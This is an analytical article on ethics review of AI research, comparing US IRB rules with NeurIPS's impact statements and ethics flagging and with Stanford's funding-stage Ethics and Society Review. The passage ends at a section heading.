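# Ethics review boards for AI research: extending the institutional review board to machine learning

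## Why do existing review boards pass over most AI research?

In ethics review, people outside a research project judge what harm it might do and have some power to change or stop it. Universities have long had such review for studies on human participants. In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve these studies before they start; many countries call it a research ethics committee. Most artificial intelligence research has no participants in the legal sense, so a team can download data, train a model, measure its accuracy and publish the result without an ethics committee looking at the work.

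Critics of this arrangement worry mainly about societal harm, meaning harm that the results of research do to a society or to groups in it, rather than harm to the study's participants. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several ways of reviewing AI research for societal harm. Two have had long trials: the ethics statements and ethics review that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, began in 2020, and Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which holds back grant money until a faculty panel has reviewed the proposal. Both are meant to fill a gap in the rules for IRBs.

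### What an IRB is and what it can do

IRBs arose from medical scandals. The best known in the United States is the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which Public Health Service doctors left Black men untreated for decades to observe the course of the disease. The outcry led to the National Research Act of 1974, which set up a national commission. In 1979 the commission issued the Belmont Report, which set out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?*, Metcalf and Crawford (2016) trace the Common Rule, the US federal regulation that sets out which research an IRB reviews and by what criteria, to that report. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and fifteen other agencies adopted a uniform set of rules in 1991, which HHS revised in 2017 (AmeriCorps, 2022).

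*Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets an institutional review board (IRB) approve a project, demand changes or refuse it. The board can later suspend research that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm to subjects. It must have at least five members, including someone whose main concerns lie outside science and someone with no other tie to the institution. University officials may block a project the board has approved, but they may not approve one it has turned down. Where the rule requires certification, the institution must certify the board's approval before federally supported research can begin.

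The board's criteria for approving a study concern the people in it. The board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks to subjects, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study could produce. It also checks that subjects are selected fairly, that they will give informed consent (or that there is good reason to waive it), and that the plan protects their privacy.

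### Two rules that leave a gap

The definition of a human subject decides whether a project reaches the board at all. Under section 46.102, a human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator does one of two things:

- obtains information or biological specimens through intervention or interaction with the person, and then uses, studies or analyzes them; or
- obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information or identifiable specimens.

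"Private" information covers behavior in settings where people can reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded, and information they gave for a specific purpose and reasonably expect not to be made public, such as a medical record. Information is "identifiable" if the investigator knows, or could readily find out, whose it is. Even when research meets the definition, section 46.104 exempts the secondary use of identifiable private information that is publicly available.

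The other rule limits what a board may consider when it reviews a project. Under section 46.111(a)(2), an IRB assessing a study's risks should not count the "possible long-range effects" of applying the study's findings. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example.

This long-range-effects clause is narrower than the thinking behind it. The Belmont Report recognized that research can harm subjects' families and society at large, though it gave the immediate subject special weight. The Tuskegee study also harmed people who were not in it. From 1975 the government made reparations to twenty-two wives, seventeen children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from the men. Under the clause, a board counts the value of new knowledge to everybody as a benefit but leaves out the harm that the same knowledge might do to everybody. The Secretary's Advisory Committee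 on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises HHS, criticized this imbalance in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). It added that AI research benefits from the imbalance because its most important harms fall on groups.

### A chatbot and a face-recognition model

Suppose a psychology lab recruits adults to talk to a chatbot about their low moods and keeps the transcripts. At the same university, a computer science lab collects a million photographs that people have posted publicly online and trains a face-recognition model on them.

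The psychologists have human subjects because they put living people into a situation for research and collect what those people type. The Common Rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless tasks with consenting adults, such as playing an online game. A talk about depression may not count as harmless, and if the lab stores names beside the transcripts, the study would need at least a limited IRB review of its privacy protections. So a board will probably want to know what the consent form tells people, who can read the transcripts, and what happens when a participant mentions suicide.

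Computer scientists who scrape photographs of faces from the web never interact with the people shown. A photograph that its owner has put on an open web page is also hard to describe as private information, and without private information or interaction there is no human subject. SACHRP considered and rejected a further argument for excluding such work, that scraped faces are not really "about" the people they show. The rejection changes little in practice, because the exemption for publicly available information would still apply. A lab needs only one ground for exemption, so public availability is enough even though faces are highly identifying.

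Even if the board decides to look at the model, the long-range-effects clause excludes the harms that people fear from face recognition, such as police arresting the wrong person or a government picking protesters out of a crowd. These harms come from applying the knowledge gained, and the victims need not appear in the training photographs. In *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022), Elisa Hurley, the executive director of the research-ethics association PRIM&R, gives the real example of a notorious 2017 study whose authors claimed that an algorithm could recognize sexual orientation from faces. Critics feared what repressive governments might do with such a tool.

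The clause also applies to the chatbot study. If the psychologists discover that a certain tone makes lonely people confide more, a company could use the finding to extract personal details from its customers. The board carefully reviews the risks to the study's participants, but this later harm to customers is outside its remit.

SACHRP offered a fairly generous reading of the clause in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). It argued that boards should weigh harm to people outside a study when the harm follows directly from the research, and leave out harm that depends on a speculative chain of events. In its example, a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders, a board may consider that the findings could stigmatize the offenders' families, but not that they could lead a government to put those families under surveillance. By this test, publishing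 a claim that faces reveal sexual orientation might count as a direct harm to gay people, but wrongful arrests by a police force that later buys a face-recognition system almost certainly would not.

Even the generous reading has had an uncertain effect. Seven months later, SACHRP's document on AI said the committee expected most IRBs to read the clause as ruling out any protection against group harms from profiling or reinforced bias. SACHRP's documents are advisory and do not represent HHS policy. A generous reading also helps only with studies that reach a board, and the face-recognition project does not.

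The third gap is that the Common Rule covers only research that federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate, so research a company funds itself is generally outside it. In the "emotional contagion" experiment, published in 2014, Facebook made the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users more positive or more negative. Cornell University's IRB approved a Cornell researcher's part in the study because Facebook's dataset already existed when he joined the analysis. Metcalf and Crawford found no sign that Facebook had submitted the experiment itself to independent review, which the law did not require.

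### Who else could do the reviewing

SACHRP conceded that research on data without identifiers can harm communities yet fall outside IRB review. It assigned the duty of preventing such harm to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors, among others. Proposals for filling this gap would have much the same groups review the research, and they differ most in what the reviewer can withhold.

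Metcalf and Crawford would keep the IRB and its power to refuse, but they reject the assumption that the risk to people depends only on what data a researcher obtains and how, because it also depends on what the researcher does with the data afterwards. One of their cases is a file of 173 million taxi rides that New York City released in 2013 with the drivers' medallion numbers disguised. Others soon recovered the numbers, which made it possible to work out a driver's annual income and guess at a home address. One researcher showed how to guess which drivers were devout Muslims from who stopped at prayer times. Research on the file could escape review because every record in it was public.

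Their proposal asked that the Common Rule recognize that public and anonymous data can cause harm depending on how it is used. It is sometimes read as a call to redefine the human subject, but they thought an entirely new definition might be unnecessary. They were objecting to a 2015 draft of the revised rule that would have moved much public-data research out of review. The final version kept an exemption for publicly available data. If the rule had adopted their proposal, a board could have asked the face-recognition lab about the people in its photographs. The board would still have needed a change to the long-range-effects clause before it could ask about the people the police might arrest.

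Section 46.101(d) of the Code of Federal Regulations lets the head of a department require that research outside the Common Rule comply with some or all of it, provided the department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates the research. In principle, a funding agency could therefore send machine-learning projects to IRBs without waiting for a new definition, but the reviews would be of little value unless the boards used different criteria.

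Peer review is another way to make researchers address the harms of their work, since they need to publish. In *It's Time to Do Something* (2018, reissued in 2021), Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues complained that computer scientists habitually describe only the benefits of their work. They wanted peer reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals include a rigorous account of "all reasonable broader impacts", both good and bad. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes this proposal with approval. A conference can impose the same condition on company and university researchers, which no reform of the IRB can do. But by the time a paper reaches a reviewer, the model usually exists, and its makers may already have released it.

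Sara Jordan proposed in 2019 that institutions set up a committee specifically for AI research. Universities already handle some other risks this way, with biosafety committees for work with hazardous organisms and radiation safety committees for radioactive materials. SACHRP advised IRBs to rely on such committees when the committees have the relevant expertise. A separate AI committee could recruit people who understand the technology, and it could freely weigh the long-range effects of projects outside the Common Rule. However, it would have only the power its institution gave it, whereas federal regulation gives IRBs the authority to stop federally funded work.

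Funders can provide some enforcement. Hecht and colleagues had already included funding proposals in their recommendation. In 2022, SACHRP recommended that HHS issue formal guidance so that the department considers harms and benefits to affected groups when deciding whether to fund AI research. Stanford's review applies this principle within one university. A funder acts before the research begins, when the design is still easy to change, but it has no control over projects that don't need a grant.

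For company researchers, the obvious reviewer is the employer. Microsoft Research has had an internal ethics review since 2013, and Facebook set up its own after the anger over its emotional contagion study. An employer can stop a project at any stage, even if nobody plans to publish it, but it also profits from the work it reviews. IRBs have a somewhat similar conflict, because the Common Rule, as Metcalf and Crawford describe it, is a system of self-regulation by research institutions. Every IRB must have an outside member and answer to a federal agency, though, and companies don't have to meet either requirement.

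### What IRBs do about AI now

IRBs do review AI, but mostly as a tool in studies that they would have reviewed anyway. Since May 2026, the University of Michigan's application form for human research has included questions about AI, under its guidance *AI Use in Human Research Studies*. Researchers must declare whether AI will interact with participants, analyze research data or produce outputs that inform the study, and whether the tool comes from the university, an outside supplier or the team itself. They should describe the data going into and out of the tool, and address the risks of bias, unreliable output and breaches of privacy or confidentiality. Where relevant, the protocol should explain how the team will detect drift in the system's performance, and the consent form should state whether participants' data will train a model. These requirements don't cover using AI to draft documents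 or take meeting notes.

These questions are sensible for the psychologists with their chatbot, but the face-recognition lab never fills out the form. Guidance at NC State University is also limited to AI in research with human subjects, and the University of Washington's guidance applies only to certain human-subjects studies led by its medical school.

Marymount University in Virginia, by contrast, has a policy, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, that requires IRB review for any research using either technology, whether or not it involves human subjects. The university expects that most such projects may qualify for exemption. Under this policy, the face-recognition lab would at least have to tell a committee what it was building. It is less clear what the committee could do with that information, because the Common Rule's criteria concern risks to subjects and cannot be applied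 to a project without any. Unless Marymount gives its board other criteria, the board would most likely find the lab's work exempt.

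## What happened when NeurIPS brought ethics into peer review?

In 2020 NeurIPS made two changes to its review process. Every author had to write a broader impact statement, a section on the possible good and bad consequences of the paper, much as Hecht and colleagues had proposed two years earlier. Technical reviewers could also use an ethics flag to mark a paper as raising an ethical concern, and the conference recruited separate ethics reviewers to assess those concerns. Both changes applied whether or not a project had human subjects. To publish at NeurIPS in 2020, even the face-recognition lab would have had to write a statement, and any reviewer could have flagged its paper.

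### What authors wrote when they had to

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include a statement on the "ethical aspects and future societal consequences" of their work, including positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count toward the eight-page limit. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) said that authors could write that a discussion was not applicable if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application.

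*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. The shortest were two words ("Not applicable"), and the longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. Statements in computer vision, the field that includes face recognition, averaged 166 words. Those in natural language processing averaged 223, even without the GPT-3 paper.

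About 10% of authors opted out of writing a statement. The rate was 25% in theory and only 2% in applications, so three-quarters of theory papers had some kind of statement even though the conference had told theorists they could skip it. The overall figure could be anywhere from 7% to 11% because Ashurst and colleagues had to judge 74 ambiguous statements, some of which implied that the exercise didn't apply and then mentioned real-world uses.

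Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and synonyms of "strength" were about twice as common as synonyms of "limitation". These word counts are a crude measure and may understate the tilt toward benefits, because an author who promises to reduce some harm may use a negative word to describe a benefit.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) gives a closer reading of 300 statements. The researchers found that authors discussed privacy, bias, labor and the environment, with very uneven precision. One team worked through how its method could affect parole decisions. Others named a technical consequence, such as a more robust system, without explaining how it would affect people, or said only that the consequences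 would depend on the application.

Researchers were not very impressed with the broader impact statements. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted papers. Most of the submitters spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than 75% believed it had no influence on the decision. When asked what would have helped most, 92% of respondents wanted examples. One commented, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The percentages are imprecise because the sample was small and recruited through social media, Slack and email lists, but they are consistent with how short most statements were.

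### A checklist replaces the statement

The 2021 program chairs, who ran that year's reviewing, replaced the compulsory section with a list of questions for authors to answer about their paper (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*). According to Ashurst and colleagues, the chairs had concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. One question was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. They could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, and the conference would not reject a paper for leaving it out.

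Most papers accepted to NeurIPS in 2021 did not discuss their societal impact. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched those papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. In 2020, about 90% of accepted papers had made at least some attempt at one.

The team's search for key phrases could have missed some discussions. The team checked only twelve of the papers that the search had passed over and found no missed discussions, but a sample that small would turn up nothing about 7% of the time even if a fifth of the passed-over papers contained one. In that case, the true share would be 46%, still below the 2020 share, so the drop is real. It seems that a large part of the 2020 statements were written only because NeurIPS required them.

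Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the discussions, chosen at random, partly to look for the mitigations that the conference's new guidelines called for. Mitigations are steps that researchers take or promise to reduce a risk they have identified. Only 26 discussions (11%) proposed a mitigation and five (2.2%) carried one out. One of the five was a faster approximation that reduced the energy needed to train a model, which seems to be a technical contribution the paper would have made anyway. More than a third of the discussions covered positive impacts, even though the instructions were now about negative ones.

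The checklist is still in use. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to consider negative impacts but doesn't require a separate section on them. Any discussion of harms in the main text now counts toward the nine-page limit, which leaves less room for results. Authors can instead put the discussion in the supplementary material, but reviewers don't have to read that.

### Could ethics alone sink a paper in 2020?

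When ethics review began at NeurIPS in 2020, only thirteen of more than 9,000 submissions reached the ethics reviewers. Under the conference's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), technical reviewers answered one question about whether the impact statement was adequate and another about whether the paper raised ethical concerns. They were to keep their overall score independent of any ethical concerns they flagged. A flagged paper went to the ethics reviewers only if it had strong technical reviews and the area chair, the senior researcher handling it, shared the concern.

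In its 2020 call for papers, NeurIPS reserved the right to reject a submission for ethical reasons "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", and the program chairs used it. They reported that four of those thirteen papers were "rejected because of ethical considerations", in an account reproduced in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity. All thirteen had strong technical reviews, so ethical concerns were probably the deciding factor for the four. Seven more were accepted on condition that the authors first make stated changes. Some had to discuss the risks properly, and others had to remove a problematic dataset. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) gives the same numbers. Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds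 until 2021, but the 2020 call and the chairs' account contradict this.

The confusion probably comes from those answers to authors' questions, where NeurIPS said that it would not reject a submission solely because of its impact statement. That still left NeurIPS free to reject a paper for being harmful. Nanayakkara and colleagues had already noticed that the two pages seemed to conflict.

A better complaint about 2020 is that outsiders could not tell what the four papers had done wrong. The blog post's author worried about the fine line between enforcing professional ethics and rejecting papers because a reviewer dislikes their questions or results. There was no public standard for telling the two apart. In *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that authors had previously had no published guidance on which practices or outcomes the conference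 would treat as ethically relevant.

### What happens to a flagged paper

In 2021 NeurIPS expanded its ethics review and sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even if its technical reviews were negative.

A paper gets an ethics review only if a technical reviewer or the area chair flags it. The reviewer can pick the kinds of expertise needed from a list, such as "privacy and security". An algorithm then assigns two ethics reviewers from a pool of 105. They write their reviews while the lab is responding to the technical reviews, so the lab already knows its technical scores when it reads the ethics reviews. The lab can reply, and the technical reviewers and area chair can join the discussion.

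The area chair then makes a decision based on both sets of reviews. If the ethics reviewers raise a serious concern, the case goes to the program chairs and the ethics review chairs, who can accept the paper, reject it or set conditions. Liu and colleagues point out that someone checks whether the authors followed the ethics reviewers' advice only when acceptance is conditional. Otherwise, a lab can promise changes, such as adding a paragraph about surveillance, and not make them.

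Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers and found that 64 of the reviews recommended adding material and six recommended removing some. One reviewer wanted the authors to drop an experiment that predicted whether people were attractive. Another objected to the use of Tiny Images, a dataset its creators had withdrawn. The authors agreed to replace it and explained that they had used it because an earlier paper did.

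Authors replied to 56 of these 96 reviews, and those who replied were always open to at least some of the suggestions. Their openness is less encouraging than it sounds, because the 50 papers include every flagged paper that the conference accepted and almost none that it rejected. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that authors replied to only 31% of all 452 ethics reviews that year.

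Some ethics reviewers were also reluctant to hold one paper responsible for the problems of a whole field. In 14 of the 96 reviews, the reviewer described the issue as part of a larger problem, and sometimes gave this as a reason not to reject the paper. This is a fair point about any single paper, but if all reviewers of face-recognition papers reasoned this way, the field's problems would never count against any of them.

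### Who gets flagged is largely luck

Reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 papers submitted in 2021, or about 2.9%. Bengio and colleagues report that the conference conditionally accepted eight papers, all of which were published, and rejected one on ethical grounds. The chairs decided that the rejected paper's authors could not realistically carry out the required mitigations before the final-version deadline. The conference's separate track for datasets and benchmarks joined the process late. Reviewers flagged ten of its papers, and the organizers rejected one partly for ethical reasons.

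The conference reviewed the ethics of far more papers than in 2020 but rejected fewer on ethical grounds. The thirteen papers of 2020 had already passed through a filter and the later 265 had not, which helps explain the difference. Flagged papers had a lower acceptance rate than submissions overall (16% against 25.6%), but the main track had only one ethical rejection, so such rejections can't directly explain much of the gap. Some reviewers flagged papers just because they didn't like them, for instance because the results were badly presented.

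That year, NeurIPS ran an experiment in which two independent committees each reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, with only three in common. If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been 23 × 22 ÷ 882, or about 0.6 papers. The actual overlap was about five times that, although the multiple is very rough with numbers this small. Still, when one committee flagged a paper, the chance that the other did too was only about one in seven, which is a bad result for anyone who wants the flag to find the papers that need attention.

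The ethics reviewers agreed with each other more often. Based on the percentages in the retrospective, they agreed on about 74% of the papers that had two ethics reviews. Both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 39% of these papers, and neither did in about 35%. Reviewers choosing at random would have agreed about half the time, since the two verdicts were about equally common.

Reviewers disagreed more often about whether a paper had adequately acknowledged the issue, giving different answers on about 35% of papers. These answers are also hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. At least one reviewer ticked the box for an unacknowledged issue on 82% of papers. If both percentages cover the same papers, that 82% must include some in which both reviewers had found no issue. The form may have confused reviewers.

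Late in the process, the program chairs ran keyword searches over the submissions and found papers that used withdrawn datasets, generated faces or voices, or dealt with surveillance. The technical reviewers had not flagged these papers, although they were among the most obvious candidates for ethics review. There is no way to know how many less obvious cases the searches missed.

Bengio and colleagues openly acknowledged these problems and recommended better guidance and automatic searches. They described ethics review at this early stage as "educational, not prohibitive", and meant it to prompt reflection. This partly answers the concern about inconsistency, because inconsistent advice does little damage, while an inconsistent filter is unfair to the authors it catches. But a process that reaches 3% of authors, chosen largely by luck, won't educate many people.

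### From 2022 to 2026

The flagging problem persisted the following year. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that they had to read 115 main-track papers by hand because the reviewers who flagged them had not chosen any category of concern. They found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the papers. The chairs also repeated their keyword searches, this time with "facial recognition" among the terms.

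They had more concerns about the datasets track, where they confirmed ethical issues in 31 papers and considered 25 of these cases serious. In another four, they recommended either rejection or conditional acceptance and left the final decision to the track's chairs.

Retrospectives from different years report different totals for the number of flags in 2022. NeurIPS (2023) marks the figures in its post as preliminary and does not explain the difference.

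| Year and source of the count | Main track | Datasets track | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, in the 2022 post | 419 | 81 | 500 |
| 2022, in the 2023 post | 362 | 112 | 474 |
| 2023, in the 2023 post | 395 | 107 | 502 |

In the 2023 post, the chairs were "heartened" that reviewers flagged fewer papers in the datasets track, and took the trends as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But by the 2022 post's count, flags in that track rose from 81 to 107. The share of papers flagged fell on either count, because submissions to the track more than doubled. A lower share could just as well mean that reviewers had become less inclined to flag papers, and after the 2021 experiment it would be unwise to treat flags as a measure of how ethical the papers are.

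The same post shows that main-track flags for discrimination, bias and fairness rose from 47 in 2022 to 122 in 2023. These counts are more reliable than the post's 2023 percentages, which appear to use the 2022 total as the denominator. Part of the increase must come from a change to the form. In 2023 main-track reviewers had to name at least one area of concern, but in 2022 they could leave the field blank or choose "I don't know", and many did.

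No flag counts for 2024, 2025 or 2026 seem to have been published. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. If reviewers still flagged main-track papers at the 2023 rate of 3.2%, about 690 papers would have needed ethics review in 2025.

The standard has become clearer. The conference drafted a Code of Ethics in 2022 and published it in 2023. In the 2026 handbook's version, the data rules cover public as well as private datasets, so the face-recognition lab cannot rely on the exemption that lets it avoid IRB review. If the lab creates a dataset of real people, it should get their explicit consent or explain why it couldn't. It should also consider whether people could use its model to discriminate or cause harm, a kind of question that the Common Rule's long-range-effects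 clause excludes from IRB review.

Most of the code lists things that researchers "should consider", but it also includes some firm prohibitions. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Under the code, researchers also should not use surveillance to predict people's sexuality, race or gender, which would probably rule out a successor to the 2017 study of sexual orientation and faces.

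The ethics reviewers' formal power has, if anything, shrunk. Before the 2020 conference, VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) quoted a statement that a flagged paper would also need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers for final acceptance. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the program committee (the technical reviewers, area chairs and program chairs) as the "sole decision-making process". Ethics reviewers advise the committee and recommend mitigations.

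Under the 2026 handbook, the program chairs can still reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality. NeurIPS expects such rejections to be rare and limited to gross violations of the code. It says that in past cases it gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

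## How does Stanford make research funding depend on ethics review?

An ethics reviewer at NeurIPS can ask for another paragraph or a different dataset, but by then the researchers have finished most of their work. Four Stanford professors wanted to reach them earlier: Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist; Margaret Levi, a political scientist; David Magnus, a bioethicist; and Debra Satz, a philosopher. In 2020 they started the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which withholds grant money until the review is complete.

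The idea grew out of a failed grant application. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Bernstein recalls an email about it in which Satz remarked that IRBs look at risks to human subjects rather than risks to human society. According to *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024), the United States is the only one of 22 countries that prohibits ethics committees from considering the effects a study could have on society, through a clause on long-range effects. The other 21 require or permit it.

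### Why funding is the lever

Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, give two reasons for reviewing at the funding stage. First, a team applying for a grant can still change its data, its model, the people it consults and how it will judge success. Second, voluntary checklists and drop-in sessions mostly attract researchers who already worry about the effects of their work, and a university has few ways to make everyone else take part. Funding is one of those ways, because AI researchers at Stanford often sought it, even though most of their work went ahead without IRB review.

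The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which runs grant competitions for the university's faculty, agreed to try the idea. James Landay, HAI's associate director, explains in the institute's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021) that HAI wanted researchers to think about social effects early but had no way to make them do it.

Bernstein and colleagues argue that the ESR doesn't threaten academic freedom, because researchers can still pursue a project with other money. That is reasonable, but it also shows how limited a funder's leverage is. The face-recognition lab could skip the review if a company sponsored its work.

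Larger funders reviewed ethics at the funding stage before Stanford did. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants to the European Union's Horizon 2020 research program filled in an ethics checklist, and how every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics review, usually after the scientific review. Applicants had to write an ethics annex only if they had declared an issue on the checklist, whereas Stanford requires every applicant to write about ethics.

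### From the statement to the grant

Applicants attach an ESR statement, usually about a page long, to their proposal. The first part describes the project's most important risks to the society it is aimed at, to groups within that society, and to the rest of the world. The second part sets out principles that researchers in the field should follow to reduce those risks, and the design decisions that apply them in this project. Applicants are told to imagine somebody else building on their work, or a company they don't control copying it.

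The organizers added the second part because early applicants would name a risk in the first and then argue that it was unlikely. That is harder to do when the form also asks for a design decision. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, a later set of instructions, suggests that applicants give a description, a principle and a commitment for each risk. For example, if employers might use a sensing algorithm for surveillance, the principle could be that the people being sensed should have control, and the commitment could be to run the algorithm on those people's own devices and keep the data there.

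HAI then runs its ordinary merit review and sends the ethics panel only the proposals it wants to fund. Two panelists read each proposal, one from its broad field, such as medicine, and one with a different perspective. Early panels included anthropologists, historians and philosophers as well as computer scientists. Both readers write comments on the risks, principles and design, and score their concern from 1 ("no concern") to 5 ("very concerned"). Applicants never see the scores. The chairs use them to choose which proposals the full panel should discuss and to help decide which teams must reply.

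After the panel meeting, every team receives anonymous comments from its two panelists, so that harsh remarks don't damage relations between colleagues. The chairs tell some teams that they will recommend the project as it stands. The other teams must send a response, which goes back to the same panelists. The chairs then draft a reply, and the exchange continues by email or in a meeting. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, this process takes one to two weeks, and the team's written responses, which can include commitments to specific mitigations, become addenda to its original statement.

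Finally, the panel sends HAI its recommendation. It can recommend against funding a project, but HAI wanted to keep the final decision. Under the later instructions, if the panel and the applicants cannot agree, the case goes to HAI's executive leadership. The panel therefore cannot deny funding itself, but applicants must complete the review to receive it.

An IRB differs from the ESR on most of these points.

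| | IRB | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Risks to the people in a study | Risks to a society, to groups in it and to the world |
| What brings a project in | Research on human subjects | An application to a participating grant program |
| What has to wait | Collecting data and paying participants | The release of the grant |
| Possible outcomes | Approval, comments to answer or, rarely, rejection | Approval, comments to answer, a request for a conversation or, rarely, a recommendation to reject |
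| If the design changes later | The team must amend its protocol | A check through the annual grant report, as planned in 2021 |

The check on later changes looks weak. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals, requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not require the team to report whether it kept its commitments to the ethics review panel.

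### A sensor for stress at work

One team from medicine and electrical engineering applied for a seed grant, the smaller kind that HAI offers, to develop a noninvasive way to sense stress at work. In its ESR statement, the team recognized that repressive governments and oppressive employers could use the technology to monitor people. The team promised to take privacy and user agency seriously but offered no principle or design feature to prevent such monitoring.

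The panelists asked which specific features would address the risk. One of them also pointed the team to earlier work on giving participants their own stress readings. After meeting with one of the chairs, the team wrote back about how it would protect its data. This did not address the objection, because a university lab's data security does not constrain an employer who buys the sensor years later. The team then promised that every paper from the project would explain the privacy-preserving parts of the design and why they mattered. The panel thought this was enough for the level of risk and recommended the grant.

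The promise answers perhaps half of the objection. A company that reads the papers will learn that a more private version is possible, and anybody can check whether the papers contain the explanation. But an employer who wants to know which workers are close to breaking down has a strong incentive to leave the privacy features out. A firmer commitment would have named the features, such as software that never sends the readings to the employer. Stanford's later advice on sensing algorithms combines such a design with a promise to promote it in papers and talks, so the organizers may have learned from cases like this one.

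The applicants for one of the large grants made a stronger commitment. They were building AI tutors, and the panelists worried that schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The applicants agreed to design the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room with the student. A school could still use it without a teacher, but the system would not be designed for that.

The panelists also feared that a tutor trained to maximize long-term engagement would concentrate on the students who were easiest to keep and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The team responded more vaguely to this concern, saying that it planned to study the problem and promising to consult experts in educational equity.

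### What the first year showed

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. All six large-grant teams had to respond to the panel's comments, as did ten of the seed-grant teams, three of them more than once. The panel eventually supported every proposal. It may have coached teams until their plans were good enough, or it may have been willing to pass almost anything. At least one panelist wanted to veto several projects.

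Panelists raised risks that applicants had missed on 26 of the 35 seed grants, including 18 of the 25 whose teams did not have to reply. Applicants wrote most often about unrepresentative data or participants, while panelists most often added harms to particular groups, such as poorer people finding an AI tool hard to use. Applicants mentioned dual use, the use of research for harmful as well as intended purposes, in ten of the statements, and panelists raised it on eight proposals.

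It is harder to tell whether any of this changed the research. In a survey, 58% of respondents agreed that the review had influenced the design of their project. *Ethics and society review*, the version of the study published in a journal that December, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, which is consistent with 15 people out of 26. Five of the 15 agreed only "somewhat". Stanford HAI reported 67% agreement among researchers who had to respond to the panel, but that is four people out of six. Among the others, 11 out of 20 agreed, and the groups are too small for the difference to be meaningful.

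The survey went only to seed-grant applicants, so it left out the six large projects, all of which had needed further review. Twelve of the 35 seed projects had no respondents.

The interviews clarify what "influenced" meant. Four of the 16 interviewees could name a concrete change. One had changed the project's guiding research question, and another had changed how the team dealt with local experts. Six more were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work later. Five thought it had changed nothing. The last said the review could have made a difference, but the panelists' concerns were about data collection, which had ended before the funding-stage review.

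Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, has publicly described how her team's project changed after review. The team was designing buildings that sense and respond to their occupants' well-being, and the panelists feared that employers would use the system to watch their staff. Privacy was already a major part of the project, but the team had not thought hard about what future employers in the building might do. It began to consider new ways to aggregate and anonymize the data, and expanded its research into how people want their information used. Billington also began arguing for privacy-preserving research in talks.

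None of this can show how much the ESR changed what researchers would have done anyway. Respondents described their own behavior, nobody had recorded their attitudes beforehand, and there was no comparison group of teams that HAI funded without a review. A few respondents had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline and the self-selection. The people who designed the process also ran the evaluation, although they brought in interviewers who were on neither the panel nor HAI's faculty. Respondents might also want another HAI grant, which gave them a reason to speak favorably of the review.

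A more solid result is that all 26 respondents were willing to go through the ESR again, though about eight would do so only if the funder required it. Those eight are the survey's best evidence for making the review compulsory, since they would skip a voluntary one.

### Coaches who wrote like reviewers

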